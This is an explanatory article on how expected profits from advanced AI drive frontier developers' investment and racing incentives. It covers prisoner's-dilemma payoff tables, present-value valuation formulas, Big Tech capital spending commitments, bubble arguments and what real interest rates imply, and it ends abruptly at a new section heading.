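# How expected profits from advanced AI shape investment and the race to build it

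## What AI developers compete for, and who decides how fast they go

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. These frontier developers spend very large sums because they expect future systems to earn far more than present ones. Many people involved also expect the leader to take most of the gain, which gives every developer a reason to hurry. Economists, AI researchers and politicians disagree about how strong that pressure is and whether hurrying serves the public.

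### What the developers expect to win

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company with such systems could sell a substitute for most of the work employers now pay people to do, a far bigger market than software. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reports that the heads of frontier developers expect AGI within years, some in fewer than five. The three economists asked contributors to their volume to take seriously what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that each match or exceed the best human minds in nearly every field and work ten to a hundred times faster than a person.

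Even a small lead could be valuable, because a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one and might extend its lead. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it expects AI research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as a business plan based on AI that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such AI.

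In the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow human adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited. In the same volume, Athey and Morton give reasons to think a few sellers will dominate whatever market there is: high fixed costs, data advantages, and network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

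Companies must spend most of the money for advanced AI before they make a profit, because they have to build data centres and train a model before customers can pay for it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving existing customers. About 80% of this spending therefore went towards products that did not yet exist.

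Investors compare money spent now with profit years away by using present value, which is what a future sum is worth today after discounting for the wait. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $100 billion is worth about $38.6 billion now if it is due in ten years and about $42.4 billion if it is due in nine. Finishing a year sooner is worth nearly $4 billion even to a developer with no rivals, and rivalry adds to the incentive to finish early.

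### Who controls the pace

Frontier developers have the most direct control over how fast they go. They divide their computing power, or compute, among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that these three uses draw on the same chips. A developer that wants to speed up capability research must therefore take compute from its customers or from safety work, or buy more. Developers also decide when to release a model.

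Developers have limited control over how fast they go, because the total amount of compute keeps growing. Gan, an economist, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an illustrative version of the model, a developer that puts half its compute into capability research gets through this period in 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter lengthens the period to only about 22 months, because the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

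That gives the suppliers of compute a say. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the data centres and chips on which Anthropic's models run, and they decide how much capacity to build and whom to sell it to. Nvidia and other chip companies supply the hardware. Google sells compute to Anthropic but also competes with it through Google DeepMind. Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's largest shareholders and main business partners, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm. A supplier that owns shares in a developer earns money both when the developer expands and when its shares rise.

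Outside investors provide capital and set its price. AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) described optimism about AI as the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, so many shareholders have a stake in fast progress. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that both companies face pressure to keep producing better models to justify those valuations. Investors may still have few votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, and a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The company's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

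Governments can speed up or slow down AI developers through what they permit, forbid, buy and subsidise. In August 2026 the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought this might in effect slow the developers down. The following month the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, sets no limit on speed. Governments also compete with one another. President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes, and many American officials fear that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone.

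### How two companies can both speed up against their own wishes

The prize in the race to build advanced AI is the profit or power the leader gets beyond what every developer would earn anyway. If each developer can count on $50 billion and the leader gets $80 billion, the prize is $30 billion.

Developers compete for that prize when one developer's effort or speed raises its own chance of winning by lowering the others'. Suppose three developers are equally likely to finish first. If one doubles its rate of progress, its chance rises from one in three to one in two, and each rival's falls to one in four.

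A firm engages in business stealing when it gains at its rivals' expense without adding to total value. If a developer wins a $1 billion contract that a rival would have served equally well, it gains only what the rival loses.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Much of that risk is an externality, because most of humanity owns no shares in Anthropic.

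Economists describe dangers of this kind by their hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. It need not be good for anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes how AI developers might reach an equilibrium by repeatedly trimming their safety precautions in response to one another, until no team can do better by changing again.

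In this example with invented numbers, two companies, A and B, each choose once between going slowly and going fast. Each earns 4 units whatever happens, and the faster one also wins a prize of 4. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of the prize, which is worth 2 on average. If either company goes fast, the added danger of a disaster lowers both companies' payoffs by 1. The resulting payoffs are as follows.

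| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

A does better by going fast whether B goes slowly (7 against 6) or fast (5 against 3). B faces the same choice, so both go fast and each gets 5, although each could have had 6 if both had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to AI developers in the summer of 2026.

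The result depends on several assumptions, starting with the size of the danger. If each company's loss from the danger rises from 1 to 3, a company that speeds up alone gets 5, less than the 6 it had, so neither wants to speed up first. But if one is already going fast, the other still does better by joining in, getting 3 instead of 1. Both going slowly and both going fast are now equilibria, and the companies need confidence in each other to keep going slowly. With this prize, the change happens when each company's loss from the danger is 2. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same division in a much fuller model. When risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does, but when risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

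In the table, the companies also choose only once, without seeing each other's choice and without an enforceable agreement. Real developers can watch one another to some extent and change course, but enforcing an agreement is harder. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

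Moving faster must also bring an advantage. If every developer had to publish its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and there would be no prize to hurry for. Finally, the table covers only what happens to the two companies, not to their customers or anyone else.

### How the subject grew

Economists studied contests like this long before there was an AI industry, usually with a patent as the prize. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms invest in research and the first to finish takes everything. With more rivals, each firm spends less but the invention arrives sooner, and the firms together invest more than is best for society. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. Neither model included a disaster that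 strikes every competitor. Armstrong and colleagues studied an AI race in which skimping on safety makes a team more likely to win and its AI more likely to cause a disaster, and papers on AI race policy followed later in the decade. OpenAI addressed this concern in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. *Their principles*, a commentary on the company's 2026 principles, points out that the promise is gone. The debate became public in 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, recount that more than a thousand people in the field signed a call for the means to slow down, several heads of AI companies supported the idea, and critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents.

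### Three claims that people run together

Much of that argument conflates three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that expected profits from advanced AI are large, that they make developers race, and that the race is bad for the public.

Large profits need not produce a race, because the prize for leading is what tempts developers to hurry, and that prize can be small even in an enormous market. Large profits can even give a developer reason to be careful, because it has more to lose. Suppose that a company can expect half the prize if nobody speeds up, and that speeding up alone would win it the whole prize but bring a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. If the prize is 4 and the company would earn 4 without it, speeding up alone raises its expected profit from 6 to 7.2. If the company would earn 40 without the prize, speeding up alone lowers its expected profit from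 42 to 39.6.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show that once a market passes a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, so a race does not prove that developers expect to benefit from it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* partly explains this by noting that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. A firm that holds back gives up its chance of winning and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

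A race that the developers regret may still be good for the public. Customers get better products sooner, and if AI speeds up medicine, some patients will live who would otherwise have died waiting. But if there is a disaster, the public's losses could far exceed the developers' lost profits. Gan's slower, coordinated pace is the one that earns the developers the most as a group. The calculation leaves out customers' gains and outsiders' losses, so it doesn't settle which pace the public should want.

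Much depends on how large the hazard is, and informed people disagree widely about that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, told Mills that he does not believe AI can be scaled up safely. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told her that people can work out how to do so safely.

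## How a forecast of profit becomes capital spending

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and power supply. It makes sense for a company only if the present value of the income the company expects from those assets is greater than their cost. For advanced AI, that present value depends on a series of linked estimates.

### From a guess about the market to a sum in today's money

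The chain begins with the size of the market, meaning everything customers might spend on advanced AI in a year. The company multiplies that by the share it expects to win, and then by its profit margin, which is the part of each dollar of revenue left after costs. The result is a yearly profit. Someone who buys a company gets many years of profit, so investors value the business at a multiple of one year's. They then multiply by the chance that all this comes about, and discount for the wait. In symbols:

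V = p × (M × s × m × k) ÷ (1 + r)^T

Here V is the value today, p the chance of success, M the yearly market, s the share, m the margin, k the multiple, r the yearly discount rate and T the number of years until the profits arrive.

Suppose that in ten years customers spend $10 trillion a year on AI, and that one company takes a fifth of it and keeps 25 cents of each dollar as profit. Its profit is $500 billion a year, and at 20 times yearly profit the business is worth $10 trillion. If the chance of this outcome is 5 percent, the expected value is $500 billion then, or about $193 billion today when discounted at 10 percent a year. An investor who puts the chance at 2 percent would value the business at about $77 billion today.

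The table below starts from the $193 billion and changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | In the example | Changed to | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 2% | $77 billion |
| Yearly market | $10 trillion | $30 trillion | $578 billion |
| Share of the market | 20% | 10% | $96 billion |
| Profit margin | 25% | 5% | $39 billion |
| Years until profit | 10 | 5 | $310 billion |
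| Discount rate | 10% | 20% | $81 billion |

Halving the chance of success, the market size, the market share or the profit margin halves the present value of the expected profits. A high discount rate reduces the value of profits due in 2040 far more than the value of profits due next year.

Investors have better evidence for some of these estimates than for others. Past returns on risky shares give a rough guide to the discount rate, and profit margins in software and heavy industry at least suggest a range. But investors have almost no evidence for estimating the chance of success. To tell from experience whether a bet has a 5 percent or a 2 percent chance of succeeding, an investor would have to see the outcomes of a few hundred similar bets, and nobody has yet seen even one company build AI that outperforms people at most work. Yet the choice between those two figures changes the result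 by $116 billion.

Small disagreements also multiply. A cautious analyst might assume a $5 trillion market, a 10 percent share, a 5 percent margin, a 2 percent chance and a wait of fifteen years at a 15 percent discount rate, which makes the opportunity worth about $1.2 billion. An optimistic analyst might assume a $30 trillion market, the original share and margin, a 10 percent chance and a wait of five years at a 10 percent discount rate, which makes it worth about $1.9 trillion. None of these assumptions is extreme on its own, but the second estimate is about 1,500 times the first.

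The case for spending more depends on how much the next dollar changes the odds of success, so even an investor who trusts the $193 billion estimate shouldn't take it as the amount to spend. In the example, each extra percentage point in the chance of success is worth about $39 billion today. A further $100 billion of chips therefore has to raise that chance by about 2.6 points to pay for itself, if it has no other benefit. If it also brings the profits forward by a year, that adds about $19 billion in value.

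A data centre built for advanced AI can usually earn money before that AI exists, because its owner can rent out the computing power while waiting for better models. This income makes the investment less dependent on an unlikely payoff from advanced AI. Google's cloud business took in $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103 percent more than a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits*.

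### What developers tell investors to expect

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. This kind of figure, called a total addressable market, is normally the yearly revenue a company would have if every possible customer bought from it. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI developer xAI, had claimed $28.5 trillion before its own share sale. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* compared both figures with the $2.4 trillion that all listed American technology companies earned the year before, and noted that SpaceX's record estimate had not kept its share price from falling. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's figure with the value of the whole US stock market. The figure is roughly 40 percent of that value.

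Thirty trillion dollars is a little under a quarter of the world's annual output. A market that size is plausible only if AI can do a large part of the work that employers now pay wages for. Even then, the figure is only the M in the formula. Benzinga's *Anthropic Wants to Go Bigger Than SpaceX* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the previous quarter's. Four quarters at that level would total about $46 billion, or about 0.15 percent of the supposed market.

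Bankers worked with a nearer date, 2028. *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, Reuters) reports that the company's valuation depended on revenue two years ahead, which is further than Wall Street usually looks. To reach $190 billion in 2028, Anthropic would have to quadruple its mid-2026 rate of sales. Fortune (2026) estimated the profit that a $2 trillion valuation would require. Large technology companies on the Nasdaq traded at 25 to 34 times their yearly profit, so a company worth $2 trillion would need to earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year to trade at the same multiple. On revenue of $195 billion, that is a profit margin of 30 to 40 percent, far above what most businesses achieve.

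Developers have not earned such profits yet. Anthropic expected its first quarterly operating profit in the spring of 2026, but that measure excludes some costs, including interest and tax. Anthropic's investor documents projected that it would become profitable in 2028, and OpenAI's projected 2030, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a study by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. OpenAI was less definite in 2019, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had "no idea how we may one day generate revenue" and would build an AI and then ask it for a way to do so.

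Forecasts that depend on rapid growth are fragile. In October, new figures suggested Anthropic's growth might have flattened. If sales stayed at the mid-2026 rate, the company would fall about three-quarters short of the low end of its 2028 forecast.

### What the companies have promised to spend

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up five companies' spending plans for 2026 from their earnings reports and calls. Most of the money goes into data centres, chips and other infrastructure for AI.

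| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet, the owner of Google | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion |
| Total | up to $828 billion |

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, so its budget has more than doubled in a year. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said in October that the company would spend "significantly more" in 2027. Several banks expect AI spending across the industry to reach $1 trillion that year.

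The companies have also signed contracts that run much further into the future. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same count, splits the sum into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's share is above $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have not begun and run for up to 30 years.

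The $3 trillion is a rough figure. It includes some things that have little to do with data centres, such as consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, and it leaves out existing leases and debts. Adding it to the $828 billion would count some spending twice, because part of this year's spending fulfils contracts signed earlier. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reported a similar estimate from Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, which found that seven companies had about $3 trillion of AI commitments that their balance sheets do not show, on top of $770 billion of debts and leases that they do. A lease generally goes onto the balance sheet when the tenant takes possession, so a company can be committed to decades of rent that its balance sheet doesn't yet show.

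Spending on this scale has left most of the companies without spare cash. Free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending, was negative in the third quarter of 2026 at every company in the table except Microsoft. Alphabet's had turned negative a quarter earlier, for the first time since the company went public in 2004. Meta's fell 91 percent in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*, and turned negative in the third. Oracle's turned negative before either of theirs, and the company doesn't expect it to be positive again until 2028. In February, the bank UBS estimated that capital spending would take almost all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow, compared with an average of 40 percent over the previous ten years (Fortune, 2026).

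Alphabet and Meta can have negative free cash flow and still be among the most profitable companies in the world, because accountants spread the cost of a building or a chip over the years the company expects to use it. That expectation is a guess. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last six years deducts about $17 billion a year from its profit, but it should deduct about $33 billion if they last only three. Chip designers bring out better models every year or so, and CNAS warns that a company that underestimates how fast old chips lose value will overvalue its data centres.

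### Who loses if demand disappoints

Shareholders are the first to lose money. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly over AI spending and partly because the chip maker Intel gave a poor forecast. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in February, had summed up the shareholders' complaint as "you're investing all our money". They had bought shares in companies that produced cash, and those companies were now spending it on construction.

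Lenders matter more as companies borrow more. Alphabet's long-term debt stood at about $98 billion in June 2026, more than four times the figure a year before. Alphabet could repay that with about a year's profit, but others couldn't repay their debts that quickly. *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (Shontell, 2026) cites estimates that private loans to AI-related companies exceed $200 billion. Much of this lending goes to smaller cloud operators and to special-purpose companies that exist only to own a particular project.

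Borrowing can make a bad project attractive to the people who choose it. Suppose a cloud company builds a $10 billion data centre with $1 billion of its own money and $9 billion of loans. The centre has a 20 percent chance of being worth $30 billion and an 80 percent chance of being worth $2 billion. Its average value is $7.6 billion, less than it cost. Ignoring interest, the owners would still get back an average of $4.2 billion on their $1 billion, because they keep everything above the debt if the project succeeds and can lose no more than they put in. The lenders would get back an average of $3.4 billion on their $9 billion. A lender who knew these odds would refuse the loan or demand far better terms, but lenders have no better evidence about them than anyone else.

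Suppliers also carry some of the risk. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI in return committed to buying Nvidia's chips. CNAS says such deals are common throughout the industry and warns that they can make demand look larger than it is and quickly spread trouble at one company to the rest. If OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would lose both a customer and an investment.

Finally, some of the loss would fall on people who did not choose to invest in AI. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by technology companies could raise the cost of capital for other businesses, and that a slump among technology companies could spread through the economy. A few of these companies make up a large part of the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, so anyone with an ordinary pension fund has a stake in them.

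### Why executives say that spending too little is the bigger mistake

The heads of the largest companies know that they may be building too much. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that underinvesting was a far greater risk than overinvesting. In September 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow would be the greater risk if superintelligence came early. In October 2026 Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, stressed how long construction takes, telling a conference, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compared the present with the early days of Amazon's cloud business, when the company invested for years before demand caught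 up. That business now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter, although its first build-out cost a fraction of the current one.

A company must build computing capacity before it knows the demand, as a shop must order stock before it knows its sales, and the same standard solution applies. If each unit of capacity the company lacks costs it $4 in lost profit and each idle unit costs it $1, it should keep building as long as the next unit has more than a one-in-five chance of being used. At exactly one in five, a 20 percent chance of gaining $4 balances an 80 percent chance of losing $1. Following this rule is the right decision even though it will usually leave the company with idle capacity.

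The argument is therefore sound when a shortage of chips costs much more than a surplus. That is most plausible for a company that can use spare chips elsewhere, as Google can in search and advertising, and that can absorb the loss if it buys too many. Microsoft, for example, earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year. Wasting $100 billion could ruin a developer with a large debt and no other business.

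The rule also depends on the profit from each extra unit, which competition can reduce. If rivals drive prices down until the company loses only 25 cents in profit for each unit it is short, it should build only the units it has at least an 80 percent chance of selling. Executives defending their budgets tend to talk about how much demand there will be, but the calculation depends just as much on what customers will pay.

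Companies can also overbuild when they all reason this way at once. If four companies each build enough to serve 40 percent of the market, they have capacity for 160 percent of it. Each may have judged its own chances sensibly, but they are counting on some of the same business, and competition for the profits that go to a market leader makes building more tempting. Brent Thill, another analyst in the February report, described "a game of leapfrog" among three or four big companies. A company may then have to spend heavily just to keep its place, and its shareholders earn much less on that money than the company forecast.

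### Whether the boom is a bubble

People who call the AI boom a bubble mean that investors are paying more for AI companies and data centres than later profits can justify. In October 2026, Chris Wood, head of global equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, said the most likely long-term outcome was massive capital destruction in the United States, meaning that much of the money would go into assets that never earn it back. Jefferies had already given its reasons after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks ‘Massive Capital Destruction’ as China Gains Edge* lists them as the growing share of Chinese open models, rising debt and falling prices for AI output.

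The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Because any cloud company can then sell access to it, nobody can charge much more than the cost of running it. Open-weight models cost users about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones and have about 30 percent of the market, according to an analysis that CNAS cites. They have also come close to the best closed models in performance. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model rivalled the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Competition from open-weight models therefore threatens both the share and the margin in the formula.

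Porat answered Wood by pointing to demand, which is strong enough to leave Alphabet short of capacity. The growth of Google's cloud revenue supports this and is evidence against the simplest version of the bubble story, in which companies build data centres that nobody wants. It doesn't settle the matter, because Wood is worried about prices several years from now, when the capacity that companies are building will be finished. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a visiting fellow there, expect this new capacity to end today's scarcity.

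MacroMicro, a commercial research firm, argues that cheap Chinese models may weaken the pricing power of model developers without reducing total demand for computing. Open-weight models still need chips to run. If the price of AI output halves and customers use three times as much, they spend 50 percent more in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Nvidia's shares fell in 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a very efficient model, then recovered when investors decided that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. CNAS considers it unclear whether this pattern will last. Even if it does, it protects companies that sell computing power more than companies that sell models, and Alphabet sells both.

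The developers' own position is weaker. Economists have known since Joseph Bertrand's work in the nineteenth century that when rival firms sell the same product, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price falls to the cost of making one more unit. In *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapur find that the market for AI output fits these conditions unusually well. At least three companies have models that perform alike, customers can see this from public benchmarks, and software that routes requests between suppliers makes it easy to switch. Narayanan and Kapur calculate how much revenue the industry would need if investors put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s and wanted it back within five years. At a net margin of 5 percent, which is higher than airlines earn, it would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year.

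That result depends almost entirely on the margin. At 25 percent, the requirement drops to between $3.2 trillion and $6.4 trillion a year, which is still more than all listed American technology companies earn today but no longer a sizeable part of the world economy. Narayanan and Kapur think developers may reach that margin. They expect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stop relying on selling raw output and to sell products that customers find hard to leave. For example, an AI agent that has worked with every team in a company accumulates knowledge that the company would lose if it changed supplier. Software companies with this kind of hold over their customers have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades.

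The pessimists have some historical support. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, prices collapsed and investors lost about $2 trillion in market value. Internet companies that had not paid for the cable later used it to carry their traffic. Narayanan and Kapur find a similar pattern in railways, electricity and aviation, where the builders of infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. But their sample is only six industries, and in two of them, cloud computing and chip manufacturing, the builders did keep much of the value. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar also disagrees about the cause, attributing the low profits in railways, electricity and telecoms to regulation rather than competition.

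### Which part of the industry might earn the money

CNAS divides the industry into three layers: infrastructure (chips and data centres), models, and applications (the products people use). Chip makers have done best so far. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia had revenue of $130 billion and a net profit margin of 56 percent, about five times the average for large American companies. These profits partly reflect a shortage of factories that can make advanced chips, and partly Nvidia's dominance. That dominance is slipping, as other designers, including Google and Amazon, had about a third of the market by the end of 2025.

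Model developers' prospects are much less certain. A new model leads for only a few months before a rival surpasses it and an open-weight model matches it, so its developer has little time to recover the cost of training. CNAS describes several ways the market could develop from there.

One developer might gain a monopoly if AI that improves itself turned a small lead into a huge one. That developer could then take most of the market and set its own profit margin, while the others would get no return on their spending.

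At the other extreme, models might become a commodity. If cheaper followers can copy each advance soon after it appears, the leaders cannot charge enough to pay for the next one, and progress at the frontier may slow. Much depends on whether followers can do this without distillation, which means training a model on the output of a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accuse Chinese companies of distillation. If the leaders can prevent it, they may keep their advantage longer.

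The market might also split, with most customers settling for a model that has about 80 percent of the best model's performance at about 10 percent of the price, and a small group, such as research laboratories, paying for the best. Frontier developers would then have a smaller market than they hope for and less reason to develop more capable models, unless they also sold cheaper ones.

Any of these outcomes could happen even if AI lives up to expectations. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that the gains will go to hardware suppliers and to companies that learn how to use AI, rather than to its developers. A pension fund could be right that AI will transform the economy and still lose money on a developer's shares. How much of an invention's value its inventors normally keep matters to the public as well as to investors, but in different ways.

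The sharpest disagreement is about the monopoly. Narayanan and Kapur consider self-improvement that leaves all rivals behind highly implausible, and plan for a competitive market. Frontier developers take the possibility seriously enough to build their businesses around it. For an investor, even a small chance of that outcome can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the example at the start of this section, the bet fails 95 times out of 100 and is still worth $193 billion. Wood's claim about the *most likely* outcome is therefore compatible with the executives' willingness to spend. Wood and the executives disagree about how likely success is and how large it would be, which are the parts of the formula with the least evidence.

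### What interest rates suggest about AI

Share prices reflect what investors think of particular companies. To gauge investors' view of AI as a whole, some economists look at real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued for this approach in a January 2023 essay and developed the argument in a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

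Their argument starts from the reasons people have to save. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has little reason to put money aside now, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then. Someone who expects humanity to be dead in twenty years has little reason either. In both cases people save less and borrow more, and interest rates must rise until enough of them are willing to lend. A standard equation combines the two effects:

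r = ρ + x + γg

The real interest rate r equals people's impatience ρ, plus the yearly chance of extinction x, plus the expected growth of consumption g multiplied by γ. The factor γ measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent and γ equal to 1, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone expected growth of 10 percent a year, the rate would be 11 percent. CNAS notes that some leaders of frontier developers have suggested growth of 10 to 20 percent.

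Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real interest rates have tended to be higher where and when people expected faster growth, which supports the equation's growth term, g. They also found that rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were far too low for investors to be expecting either explosive growth or extinction within that time. Either investors thought that AI with such effects was a long way off, or bonds were badly mispriced. If bonds were mispriced, anyone who recognized it could borrow cheaply and spend the money before rates rose.

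That reading of the market predates most of the spending described above. Interest rates also respond to other things, such as government borrowing, inflation policy and the age of the population, so a rise would not prove that investors had changed their minds about AI. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions to build data centres could push rates up by themselves. Few investors trade on events 30 years away, so the prices of very long bonds may reflect habit more than considered forecasts.

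The equation also implies that the forecasts that make AI profits look enormous call for a higher discount rate, which reduces what each dollar of those profits is worth now. If faster growth adds eight points to interest rates, an investor who discounted the $10 trillion prospect at 10 percent should use 18 percent instead, and the prospect's present value falls from $193 billion to about $96 billion.

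Caleb Maresca gives a different reason for interest rates to rise in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). He uses a standard model of economic growth, in which households decide how much to consume and save. AI becomes able to do people's work at an uncertain date, with the timing based on published forecasts. The income that used to go to workers then goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Maresca's main assumption is that each household's share of this AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the baseline case the share is proportional, so a household with twice the wealth gets twice the AI labour.

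Households in the model therefore save both to earn the ordinary return on capital and to gain a larger claim on the AI economy. Suppose a household sees a 5 percent chance that AI will arrive within a year, and thinks an extra dollar of wealth would then bring it AI labour worth $2. Holding the dollar through the year is worth about ten cents more than the ordinary return. A household that lends the dollar instead will want to be compensated for losing those ten cents.

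If AI labour is allocated in proportion to wealth, Maresca finds one-year interest rates of 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent if wealth has no effect on the allocation. The return on productive capital does not rise with interest rates, because households accumulate so many machines and buildings that each one earns less. They accept the lower return because ownership also gives them a claim on AI labour. The extra saving is partly futile, because if every household increases its saving in the same proportion, each consumes less and still gets the share it would have had anyway. Companies that build data centres to keep up with one another are in a similar position.

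The result depends mostly on the assumption that wealthier households will receive more of the income from AI. A government might tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds, and saving would then gain a household much less. The income might also go mainly to shareholders of a few companies, in which case even a wealthy household would get little if its money were in a house and a savings account. And many families have no spare income to save, whatever they expect from AI.

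The model also assumes that household saving doesn't affect when AI arrives. In reality, some of those savings pay for chips, data centres and research, which may bring that date forward. If households then expected AI sooner, they would have less time to build up wealth and more reason to hurry, which would send still more money into AI. Maresca's figure of 10 to 16 percent leaves out this feedback, which could push short-term rates higher still. Investors who act on a forecast of early AI would also help make it come true, even if the profits they hoped for went to somebody else.

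## Why a prize for the leader makes every developer speed up

A developer that expects the leader to win a prize must decide how much to spend on winning it while its rivals make the same decision. In the simplest economic model of such a contest, the developers together spend much of what the prize is worth, but each has the same chance of winning as if they had all spent far less.

### The simplest contest

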